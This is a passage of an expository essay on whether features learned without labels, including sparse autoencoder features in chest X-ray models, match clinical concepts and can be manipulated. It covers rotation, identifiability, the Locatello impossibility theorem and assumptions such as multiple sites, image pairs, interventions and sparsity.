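# Do Features Learned Without Labels Mean Anything to Experts, and Can They Be Changed?

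## What is asked of a learned feature

Unsupervised feature extraction means learning a set of features from data that carry no labels for the concepts of interest. A feature here is any quantity that a program computes from raw data or from the internal activity of a neural network, such as a weighted sum of pixels, a direction in the network's activity, or membership of a group. The approach is appealing partly because labels are expensive, especially in medicine, where a specialist has to write them. It is also appealing because a large network trained on many images holds a lot of information in a form nobody can read, and a smaller or sparser set of features might make it readable. In both cases, the user hopes that someone in the field would recognise what the features represent.

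Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, warned that this hope has nothing to secure it. They wanted to explain why a neural network classified one chest X-ray as pneumonia and another as clear, and they wanted the explanation in terms of causes: which property of the image, if it were different, would make the network's answer different? Single pixels were useless for this, because one pixel contributes almost nothing and no doctor reasons in pixels. They needed a short list of higher-level features, and they considered whether a program could find the list unaided. Unsupervised techniques may serve in some contexts, they wrote, but in general there is no guarantee that the resulting features will be clinically meaningful or will correspond to anything in the domain that someone could manipulate. (For their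 own experiments they fell back on annotations that came with the data.)

The claim is only that the procedure does not ensure that a learned feature matches a clinical concept. Many features may still match one, but someone has to check whether they do.

Sani and his co-authors count a feature as interpretable if it corresponds to "human-understandable and potentially manipulable elements of the application domain", such as effusion in the lung. The feature must first be domain-meaningful (in medicine, "clinically meaningful"), which means that it matches a concept experts in the field use or would accept. It must also correspond to something that could potentially be manipulated by an intervention. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside instead of observing that it has that value. For example, fluid around the lung is common among patients who have a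 chest drain, because doctors use drains to remove it, so p(fluid | drain) is high. But putting drains into people picked at random would not give them fluid, so p(fluid | do(drain)) is not high.

A feature can meet one of the two demands without meeting the other. A patient's age, for example, is a valid clinical concept, but nobody can change it. The exposure setting of the X-ray machine is easy to change but has no bearing on the diagnosis.

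Most of what follows uses one example, pleural effusion ("effusion" for short), which is fluid that collects between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray film, a radiologist typically sees white at the base of the chest where the dark, air-filled lung should be. The computer has only pixel intensities, over a million for a film of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and none is labelled "effusion". Suppose that an extraction method, run on many unlabelled films, returns a feature that is high on films with effusion and low on most others. We will call it the effusion feature for now.

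### What the methods optimise

Every method below takes a vector x, which may be the pixels of a film or a network's internal activity when it processes the film. It then picks features that minimize or maximize some number.

Principal component analysis finds a few directions that preserve as much of x as possible. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks*, an engineering paper, gives the usual objective, which is to choose directions w₁, …, w_q that minimise the average squared distance between x and its projection onto them, Σ w_k w_kᵀ x. These directions also retain the most variance. In chest films, much of the variance presumably comes from exposure, body size and the patient's position. A small effusion changes few pixels, so the method may well discard it along with other low-variance detail.

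Independent component analysis also learns a linear transform of x, but its components should be as independent of one another as possible and non-Gaussian, meaning not distributed along a bell curve (Hyvärinen, 2013, *Independent component analysis*). Clinical concepts are often not independent. Heart failure, for example, enlarges the heart and also causes effusions, so the two findings tend to occur together. A method that rewards independence may therefore be less likely to learn a pair of components that closely match them.

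A variational autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over a short code z, whose entries stand for latent variables (unobserved quantities assumed to have helped produce the data). The decoder turns z back into x. Training maximises E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises differences between q(z | x) and a fixed, simple distribution p(z), usually a standard bell curve for each entry. Neither term rewards the model for giving effusion its own entry.

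Clustering sorts the films into groups, and each film's group is its feature. K-means, a common version, places k centres and assigns each film to the nearest one, so that the total squared distance from films to their centres is as small as possible. If films from two hospitals' machines differ more than films of sick and healthy lungs do, the clusters will tend to match the hospitals.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need more space, since much of the recent work on medical images and on language models uses them.

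### The form of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE usually works on the internal activity of an already trained network. Let x be that activity at one layer, a list of n numbers. The SAE computes a code z = f(x) with m entries, where m is normally much larger than n, and reconstructs x as Dz. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the network's activity, and the columns together form the dictionary. The entry z_i is the amount of direction i that goes into the reconstruction. A "feature" of an SAE is one such entry together with its direction.

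In the baseline version, which Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, set out before modifying it, f multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. Leaving out the constant offsets, training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over the data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, so that the SAE pays for every direction it uses, and most entries end up at exactly zero. The number λ sets the rate of exchange between the two. The formula has a loophole: the SAE could shrink all of z and lengthen the columns of D to compensate, which lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction as it was. Designers close it by fixing the length of the columns or by counting that length in the penalty.

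The reason for using so many directions is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, and that any one input uses only a few of them. Researchers use an SAE to try to recover those directions. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied one to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They expanded 512 dimensions into 8,192 directions, with about 0.2 per cent active at a time. They also acknowledged that the hypothesis may not hold everywhere. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to MAIRA-2, a model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Their SAE has 16,384 directions for 4,096 dimensions, and on average 256 are active for each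 token, the small unit of text or image that the model processes.

Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Bouzid and colleagues drop the λ penalty and keep only the largest entries of the code, up to a fixed average number per input. They also require good reconstructions from several nested dictionaries at once, including the smallest, in the hope of learning broad features first and finer ones after. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) use the same scheme on CT and MRI images, with reconstruction error as the only objective. They also trained SAEs on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about anatomy, and they point out that a sparse code can reproduce such a network's activity faithfully while encoding nothing meaningful. This is to be expected, because their objective, like the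 other four, contains no term for radiologists, diseases or treatments.

An SAE is trained without labels, but the underlying network may not have been. MedCLIP learned from reports as well as images, and MAIRA-2 learned to write reports, so radiologists' vocabulary had already shaped the activations on which the SAEs were trained. This probably makes an effusion feature more likely, but it doesn't push the SAE to represent effusion with one direction instead of spreading it over six or merging it with an enlarged heart.

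After training, a person or, more often, another model names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest and describing what they share. Renzulli and colleagues list one feature named this way as "Large left pleural effusion with possible loculation" (fluid trapped in pockets). Such a name is a hypothesis about the feature.

### Five claims that people run together

"The model has learned an effusion feature" can mean at least five things.

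1. The feature recurs. Train again on the same films with another seed (the number that fixes the random starting point) and the feature comes back.
2. The feature beats a random one. It separates films with effusion from films without it better than a direction picked at random does, or a feature taken from an untrained network.
3. The name is right. The feature is high when there is fluid around the lung and low when there is none, on awkward films as well as typical ones.
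4. The feature is manipulable in the model. Raising it inside the network makes the network report an effusion, and lowering it makes the effusion disappear from the report.
5. The feature is manipulable in the world. It corresponds to something in the patient that an action could change.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about neural networks using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational claims are about which things occur together, interventional claims are about what happens when someone changes something, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to establish the next kind. The first three items in the list are associational, because one can check them by looking at features and films without changing the network or the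 patient. The last two are interventional, but one is about changing a network and the other about changing a human body.

It is easy to see how each claim could hold while the one after it fails.

A feature may recur on every run without depending on anything the trained network learned about lungs. A large effusion turns much of the lower chest white, so a feature that only measured whiteness in the lower half of the film would be high on many films with effusion. It would probably also recur on every run, because films differ so much in brightness. But an untrained network also passes on brightness, in scrambled form, and a feature taken from it might pick out the effusions just as well.

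Suppose the feature beats its random baselines by a wide margin but responds to the drain. Effusions are far more common on films that show a drain than on films that don't, so the feature scores very well even though the name "effusion" is wrong. The mistake shows only on films with one but not the other, such as when the fluid has gone but the drain is still in, or when the fluid is new and no drain has been placed yet. Renzulli and colleagues allow for this when they say that a shared concept may be a device, the patient's position or an image artefact. Some of the names in their list combine a device with a finding, as in "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema", and a reader can't tell from the name alone which of the two the feature responds to.

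Even a correctly named feature may not affect the network's output. Suppose ours tracks the fluid perfectly, with or without a drain. The later layers may still get their information about effusion from some other direction rather than this one, and raising the feature would then leave the report unchanged. A similar limit applies to a probe, a simple classifier trained with labels to read a concept from a network's activity. Joshi and colleagues stress that a probe's success shows that the concept can be decoded, but does not measure how the output would change if someone altered the concept.

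The wording misleads most when a claim moves from the model to the world. Bouzid and colleagues' pipeline described one feature as "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies". They steer with this feature, which means changing the network's activity along the feature's direction while the network runs. To do this, they multiply the feature's column of D by 10 and add it to the activity of a middle layer at every token. In one example, the original report stated that no pleural effusion was present, and the steered report described a small left pleural effusion. Steering changed the report, but the patient has the same amount of fluid as before. Sani and colleagues suggest testing what a network responds to by making realistic changes to its input, such as editing an X-ray to show an effusion. This would also leave the patient's chest unchanged, because it intervenes only on the image.

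A feature that really tracks effusions would often pass the fifth test, but that is because effusions are treatable, which the steering result does not show. MAIRA-2 can take in a patient's previous film along with the current one, so it could have a feature for "effusion on the previous film". That feature might recur, outperform every random alternative, be accurately named and steer the report's comparisons with the earlier study, yet no action today could change the fluid that was there last month. Testing the ordinary effusion feature would mean draining the fluid, taking another film and seeing whether the feature's activation falls. Even a clear fall would not show that draining was worth doing, since an effusion is usually a consequence of something else, such as heart failure, infection or cancer, and the fluid can come back.

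The order of the list is convenient for testing, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A feature that appeared in only one training run may still steer reports. The feature that responds to drains might also steer reports towards effusion, if the network has learned that the two go together and mentions one when it detects the other. The steering would then support the fourth claim, but it would not show that "effusion" is the right name for the feature, which is the third claim.

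## Why the data alone do not single out the right features

None of the objectives in the previous section contains a term for effusions. A model that reproduces the films well may not find fluid and heart size, even if these are what make one film differ from another. An example with two factors and a little arithmetic shows why.

### Two factors and a rotation

Let z₁ be the amount of fluid around a patient's lung and z₂ the size of the heart. Put both on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and are independent. In real patients the two are linked, but independence should make the program's job easier. The program sees neither factor. It sees two measurements from the film, the whiteness at the base of the chest and the width of the heart's shadow:

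x₁ = 3z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

Now define a second pair of factors by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Each has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has exactly the same distribution as the pair (z₁, z₂). The measurements in terms of the new pair are

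x₁ = 2.83u₁ + 1.41u₂

x₂ = 2.12u₁ − 0.71u₂

Both pairs of features fit every film equally well, but changing a feature gives different results in each pair, as the table shows for a patient with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0.

| | z₁ (fluid) | z₂ (heart) | u₁ | u₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 6 | 2 |
| After raising z₁ by 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 9 | 3 |
| After raising u₁ by 1 instead | 2.71 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 1.41 | 8.83 | 4.12 |

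Adding one unit of fluid without changing the heart moves both rotated features by 0.71. Raising u₁ alone by one unit would mean adding 0.71 units of fluid and enlarging the heart by 0.71 units at the same time, which no treatment does. A program that returned u₁ and u₂ would give its user two independent features that fit the data perfectly, but neither would represent fluid alone. Rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another pair that fits just as well.

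Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that counting shows the model here is not identifiable. A Gaussian distribution depends only on its means, variances and covariances. Two measurements centred on zero therefore give only three numbers (variances of 10 and 5 and a covariance of 5) to determine four coefficients. Ten such measurements give 55 numbers for 100 coefficients.

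Principal component analysis does return a single answer in this example, because it finds the direction of greatest variance, but nothing connects that criterion to anatomy. Rescaled to variance 1, its first component is 0.85z₁ + 0.53z₂, another mixture of fluid and heart size.

Rotating the features loses no information. Given some labelled films, a probe could learn that fluid equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and recover it perfectly. Any rotation therefore works for predicting fluid, but the ambiguity matters when someone wants to name a single feature or change it on its own.

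### The dispute over rotation in psychology

Psychologists met this problem long before deep networks existed. Charles Spearman had explained the correlations among test scores by one general factor common to all the tests. In *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931), L. L. Thurstone objected that some factors are common to several tests but absent from the rest, which Spearman's method could handle only indirectly, and he wanted to use several factors at once. With two or more factors, the axes can be rotated, so the analyst has to decide where to place them, a choice that does not arise with a single factor.

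Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use an exam to illustrate the history of factor rotation. A program compresses each student's answers to two numbers. After the analyst rotates the axes, one looks like linguistic ability and the other like mathematical ability. The rotation doesn't change how well the two numbers reproduce the answers. The most popular method for choosing a rotation is Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. In the form that Rohe and Zeng study, it picks the rotation that makes the squared scores on each axis vary as much as possible, which favours axes on which most students score near zero and a few score high or low.

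Spearman and many others objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin formalized the objection by proving that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. The statistician Cosma Shalizi later asked, if anyone can rotate the factors without consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Rohe and Zeng found textbooks that presented the proof but still recommended rotation because in practice it often made the factors easier to interpret.

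That is weak evidence by itself, because an analyst who looks for readable axes will probably find some. But Rohe and Zeng argue that critics missed a sound basis for the practice, which is that the factors in real data are often not Gaussian.

### Why non-Gaussian factors rescue the linear case

Suppose fluid and heart size are each spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which again gives a variance of 1. Plotted against each other, the patients fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. The features u₁ and u₂ are still uncorrelated but no longer independent: when u₁ takes its largest value, 2.45, u₂ must be 0, but when u₁ is 0, u₂ can be anything from −2.45 to 2.45. A program that requires independent features will therefore reject the rotated pair.

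The argument extends to any smooth densities. Write L₁ and L₂ for the logarithms of the densities of z₁ and z₂. If u₁ and u₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂, and differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. Carrying out the differentiation gives

½[L₁″(z₁) − L₂″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

The first term depends only on z₁ and the second only on z₂, so both must be constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, and only Gaussian densities have quadratic log-densities. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general case, with any number of factors and any rotation, in much the same way. The factors can still be identified if only one of them is Gaussian. The 2021 paper *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* traces the result to the Darmois–Skitovich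 theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian.

Independent component analysis uses this. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the method looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. One measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for the evenly spread factors above and 2.4 for their 45-degree mixtures. The method can't recover the order, sign or scale of the factors, but this is rarely a problem.

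Varimax succeeds for a similar reason. Rohe and Zeng show that it recovers independent factors whose kurtosis is above 3, and that any factor that is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases meets this condition. In word counts from 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they found the streaks that such factors produce in scatter plots, and Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

The closer the factors are to a Gaussian distribution, the less their shape helps identify the right rotation. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sample size that is enough for Varimax to find the rotation. Near the Gaussian case, this sample size grows as 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the factors' kurtosis (3 for a Gaussian), so halving the distance between κ and 3 quadruples the sample size. It is not known whether fewer samples would be enough.

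### Why the rescue fails when the mixing is nonlinear

All of this assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors. Chest films violate this assumption because enough fluid hides the edge of the heart, so the effect of heart size on a pixel depends on the amount of fluid. Variational autoencoders are attractive largely because their networks can represent such effects, but the same flexibility means that different sets of factors can again fit the data equally well.

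The mathematician Georges Darmois gave the construction in 1952. Take the whiteness x₁ as the first component. For the second, rank each film's heart width x₂ among all films with the same whiteness. A film whose heart shadow is wider than 80 per cent of them gets 0.8. In symbols, the second component is

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every level of whiteness, so the two are independent. Together they determine both measurements, because anyone who knows the whiteness and the rank can look up the width. They fully meet the standard of independence, even though whiteness is a mixture of fluid and heart size.

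One could also start from x₁ + x₂, or almost any other smooth combination, and build a partner for it in the same way. Making the factors non-Gaussian no longer prevents this. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one can then stretch each component to have any distribution, including that of the true factor. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction works even when the true factors are not independent.

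Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction and showed how to build families of solutions. Without restrictions on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by much more than order and scale. When they severely restricted the problem, to two factors and a mixing function that preserves angles, they proved that the solution is unique up to a rotation. The general result still stands, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from it to study how extra information can help.

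Variational autoencoders usually have both the older problem and the newer one. Since p(z) is typically a standard Gaussian, one can rotate the code as in the first example and let the decoder undo the rotation without changing the distribution of films that the model generates.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

By the late 2010s, many researchers were modifying variational autoencoders to try to learn disentangled representations, in which each feature tracks exactly one underlying factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) proved that no such method can succeed on every kind of data.

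They imagine that the world first draws factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) from a distribution with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which makes the factors independent, and then draws an observation x from p(x | z). Their Theorem 1 states that, if there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for every i and j, almost everywhere, so that changing any one factor changes every entry of f(z).

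The proof builds such a function in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, P(zᵢ ≤ v) for a value v. This turns it into a variable spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution was.
2. Convert each percentile into the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate them, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. As in the example with fluid and heart size, the results are again independent standard Gaussians, but each is a mixture of all the factors.
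4. Undo the second step and then the first, so that each entry gets back the distribution of the factor it replaces.

When the factors are evenly spread, a plain rotation turns their square into a diamond, so the rotation can be detected. Because of the detour, the theorem's function fills the same square evenly, so its effect can't be detected from the shape.

Suppose fluid and heart size are measured in percentiles, which makes the first step trivial. A patient at the 84th percentile for fluid and the 50th for heart size has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. The 45-degree rotation gives 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back gives feature values of 0.76 and 0.76. If fluid rises to the 98th percentile and heart size stays the same, the Gaussian values become about 2 and 0, the rotated values become 1.41 and 1.41, and both features rise to 0.92. Changing one factor changes both features, even though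 the features, like the factors, are independent and uniformly distributed across patients.

Two possible worlds can produce the same films with the same probabilities. In the first, the factors z produce the films. In the second, the factors are ẑ = f(z), and films arise by applying the inverse of f to ẑ and then following the same process as in the first world. An unsupervised method has only the films to learn from, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If its features line up one to one with z, they are entangled with ẑ, and the method has failed in the second world.

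A better fit can't show which world is the real one, because the two models assign the same probability to every film, including films held back for testing. A larger archive would give a more exact estimate of p(x), but p(x) is the same in both worlds. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress that the problem remains even with infinite data, whereas a simple classifier given infinite labeled data would converge on the right answer.

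The theorem covers only independent factors. Its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones but did not prove it.

### What happened in 14,000 training runs

A proof that failure is possible doesn't show how often it happens, so the same team also ran an experiment. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report the fuller version in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds, on eight data sets, for a total of 14,400 models. All the models had the same architecture and a code of ten entries.

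The data sets contained simple images, such as flat shapes, cars, toys and a robotic arm, whose true factors (shape, position, colour and so on) are known. The researchers used these factors to score the models but not to train them. One score, the mutual information gap, is the amount of information that the most informative entry of the code gives about a factor, minus the amount that the second most informative entry gives. A large gap means that more or less only one entry encodes the factor. For another score, the researchers fix one factor, vary the rest, and check whether the entry that varies least identifies the fixed factor.

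On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones, and no method was consistently best. For someone who trains one model on one archive of films, much of the outcome therefore depends on the random seed.

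Users cannot get around this variation by training fifty models and keeping the best, because the scores that identify the best model require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried to pick good runs without labels, using the reconstruction error, the penalty term that compares the code with its fixed distribution, the overall training objective, and the dependence among the entries of the code. None of these correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores.

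They then tried choosing the settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. In 10,000 simulated choices, they counted how often a model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a model picked at random. It did so 81.9 per cent of the time when the data set and the score stayed the same and only the seed changed, but that approach requires labels for the data one cares about. With a different data set the figure fell to 59.6 per cent, and with a different score as well it fell to 52.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

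The penalties mostly had their intended effect on random samples from the encoder's distribution q(z | x), whose entries were close to uncorrelated. But users normally take the mean of that distribution as the feature, and the entries of the mean were often strongly correlated, in some methods more so as the penalty grew. Disentanglement scores don't always agree either. Of two models that looked about equally disentangled to the eye, one had twice the mutual information gap of the other (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower value on another common score (0.77 against 0.94).

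The experiment has limits. The images are far simpler than chest films, and the researchers fixed the penalty strengths in advance, acknowledging that some methods might have done better with others. All the models belong to one family, which was the leading approach at the time. The differences between seeds need not come from the ambiguity in the theorem, since training can also get stuck in a poor solution. Still, simple images with a few cleanly separated factors should be easier for these methods, and even there the researchers could not tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

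### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary generative models. It implies that every method fails on some possible model, but that model may be nothing like the real world. Real images have structure, and a given architecture and training procedure will reach some solutions more readily than others. If the solution it reaches most readily matches the true factors, it can find them without labels.

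Locatello and colleagues make this reply themselves. Right after the theorem, they write that it "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice", because suitable inductive biases could exploit the structure of real data. An inductive bias is anything that makes a method favour one solution over others that fit equally well. They add in their commentary that some models may naturally converge on the true factors instead of the entangled alternative.

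The reply is correct, and the percentile example shows how it could work. A decoder for the entangled code must unstretch it, rotate it and stretch it again before it can draw a film, and a network that learns simple functions more easily might well avoid such a code. Simplicity helps much less when the factors are Gaussian, because the rotation is then a single matrix that the decoder's first layer can absorb with almost no added complexity. The encoder may still favour some rotations over others, since the usual design treats the entries of the code as independent once the film is given. But the favoured rotation may not be the one that puts fluid on its own axis.

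The experiments partly support the reply, because some runs scored well and that would be unlikely by chance alone. But the preference was too weak to outweigh the effect of the random seed.

According to the paper, the model's bias must also single out a solution, and that solution must be the true one for the data at hand. Principal component analysis meets the first condition but can fail the second, as it did with fluid and heart size. The theorem implies that nobody can check the second condition by looking at unlabelled films. Checking it requires knowledge of how the data arose. Several mathematical results make this precise. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), for instance, proves that one can recover the factors without labels if the mixing function meets certain conditions, and other proofs rely on time order or on an extra observed variable.

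The impossibility theorem does not strictly cover sparse autoencoders. Their decoder is linear and their codes, which are almost always zero, are far from Gaussian, so they more closely resemble the linear case, in which non-Gaussian factors can be identified. However, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the basic proof for independent component analysis assumes as many components as measurements and no noise, while methods that learn a large dictionary have more components than measurements and usually some noise. Neither the proof nor the impossibility theorem therefore applies directly, and one has to measure whether two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity find the same directions.

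## Choosing an assumption that makes features recoverable

To tell fluid and heart size apart from their mixtures, a program needs something beyond the overall distribution of the films. Researchers have recorded an extra variable with each film, collected films in pairs, intervened on the patients or cells, or assumed that only a few features are active at once. Each approach has theorems about what a program can recover, but they hold only if the data arose in the way they assume.

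### An extra variable, such as site or date

Most archives store the date and hospital with each film, even when nobody has written down a finding. Suppose fluid and heart size both have variance 1 at one hospital. At a second hospital, which has a large cancer ward, fluid has variance 4 and heart size still has variance 1. The rotated features (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have covariance (var z₁ − var z₂)/2, which is 0 at the first hospital and 1.5 at the second, where their correlation is 0.6. A program that requires features to be independent within each hospital will therefore reject the rotation, which it could not do with films from only one of the hospitals.

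Some differences between hospitals don't help rule out the rotation. If both variances are four times larger at the second hospital, the covariance stays at 0, so the rotation still can't be ruled out. The same is true if the second hospital's patients differ only in having more fluid on average.

Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear mixing in 2020 with the identifiable variational autoencoder. It replaces the fixed distribution p(z) in the usual objective with a learned one that depends on the extra variable s:

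p(z | s) = p(z₁ | s) p(z₂ | s) … p(z_n | s)

The factors must be independent once s is known. The mixing function must be the same for every value of s, and it must not map two different sets of factors to the same film. s must also change the factors in enough different ways. If the factors are Gaussian, and both their means and variances depend on s, the proof requires 2n + 1 suitable values of s for n factors, so two factors need five hospitals and ten need 21. If these conditions hold and data is unlimited, the model recovers every factor, though their order may change and each may be rescaled separately.

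In an archive from 21 hospitals, the machines also differ between hospitals. A different detector changes how anatomy turns into pixels, which breaks the requirement of a single mixing function. Time may be a safer choice than hospital, for instance with films from one machine over several years, or images of a cell culture as it grows. Independence would still be doubtful for the films, since heart failure links fluid and heart size in every year.

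### Pairs that differ in few factors

Two films of one patient, taken an hour apart, may differ only in the amount of fluid. That difference changes both rotated features but only one feature of the correct pair. A program that must account for the difference by changing as few features as possible will therefore avoid the rotated pair, even without a label for what changed.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved in 2020 that such pairs can be enough if the program is told how many factors differ, even if it isn't told which ones. In their practical method, the encoder processes both images, and the program treats the entries that differ least between the two encodings as shared. It averages each shared entry over the pair before decoding, so only the remaining entries can account for the difference between the images. Again, the recovered factors may be reordered and rescaled.

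The factors that change have to vary from pair to pair. Diuretics, which make the kidneys remove water, can shrink both an effusion and an overfilled heart. If every pair showed a patient before and after diuretics, the two factors would always change together and the program could not separate them. Repeat films are common in hospitals, but patients breathe in to a different depth and stand in a slightly different position each time, so more factors change than intended. A laboratory can come closer to the assumption by scanning one tissue slide on two scanners, so that only scanner-related factors change.

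A related approach, multiview learning, uses two recordings made at the same time, such as an X-ray and an electrocardiogram. It recovers the factors that affect both recordings, but generally only as a group, so each feature may still mix several of them.

### Interventions on the latent variables

Both approaches usually assume that factors are independent, but many clinical findings are not. Causal representation learning tries to recover latent variables together with the causal relations among them, and many of its methods use data from interventions. An intervention on one factor changes the mechanism that produces it but not the mechanisms that produce the others. With the correct features, only that one mechanism changes, whereas features that mix several factors make it appear that several mechanisms changed.

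Buchholz and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023. In their setting, the factors may cause one another only through linear relations with Gaussian noise, but the mixing function may be nonlinear. The program needs one data set without interventions and one for each factor, collected under an intervention on that factor. These data sets don't have to be labeled with the factor that was changed. The program can then recover the factors, up to order and scale, and the graph showing which factors cause which.

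Gene-editing screens come closest to this, because they switch off one known gene in each cell and cover thousands of genes. But a gene is not necessarily a latent variable, and switching one off may change several latent variables at once, such as the cell's size and its stress response. Clinical data rarely contain an intervention on a single factor. Even draining an effusion changes two things in the X-ray, because it removes fluid and adds a visible drain.

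### A test on a simple physical system

Researchers usually test such methods on synthetic data generated to fit the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, using a machine whose factors they could set. The machine is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two polarising filters on rotating frames, a camera and several light sensors. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

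Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the squared cosine of the angle between them, plus a small constant. Reflections at the edge of the image reveal each filter's angle, so different settings give different images. An ordinary model trained with the true settings as labels recovered all five factors reliably from new images, so the images contain the information. The researchers also built a noise-free simulator that produces similar images from the same settings.

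The researchers tested one method from each of three families. They gave the method of Buchholz and colleagues 60,000 images, 10,000 without any intervention and 10,000 for an intervention on each factor, and drew the settings from the kind of linear causal model that the method assumes. The recovered factors had a mean correlation with the true ones of 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real images. The number of wrong edges in the estimated causal graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6, and five random starts produced five very different graphs.

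A multiview method treated the camera images and groups of sensor readings as separate views. It predicted the factors that two views shared better than the others, but it failed to separate the two filter angles, even when one view was a sensor reading that tracked the second angle almost perfectly. The remaining method, which learns from sequences with interventions, did not recover the factors consistently either. Most of the methods already failed on the simulated images.

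Noise probably explains why the method of Buchholz and colleagues failed in the tunnel. Its implementation assumes that a given setting always produces exactly the same image, but the tunnel's lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and its sensors add errors. The strength of both effects at the camera depends on the filter angles. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect small shifts in the latent variables and that noise leaves it too little statistical power to do so. Noise cannot explain the failures on simulated images. For those, Gamella and colleagues point to poor reproducibility, having found that preprocessing, network design and training details drastically affected some methods.

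The test covered only three methods. It also provides little evidence about assumptions on the causal relations among the factors, because the experimenters chose those relations. It does show that an assumption can appear to hold and still fail in a detail that matters. X-ray detectors are also noisy, and nobody can set a patient's factors by hand to check the result.

### Sparsity and the restricted isometry condition

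Sparsity needs no extra variable, pairs or interventions, which helps explain why SAEs have spread so quickly. But a sparse code may not be unique, even when the dictionary D is known.

Suppose a network has only two dimensions and a dictionary of four directions of length 1. Direction d₁ = (1, 0) stands for fluid and d₂ = (0, 1) for an enlarged heart. The other two are mixtures: d₃ = (0.894, 0.447) is mostly fluid and d₄ = (0.447, 0.894) is mostly heart. A film with both findings has activity (1, 1), and the code may use two directions. Both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄ fit this activity exactly. The λ penalty would favour the mixtures, because their coefficients add up to 1.49 instead of 2.

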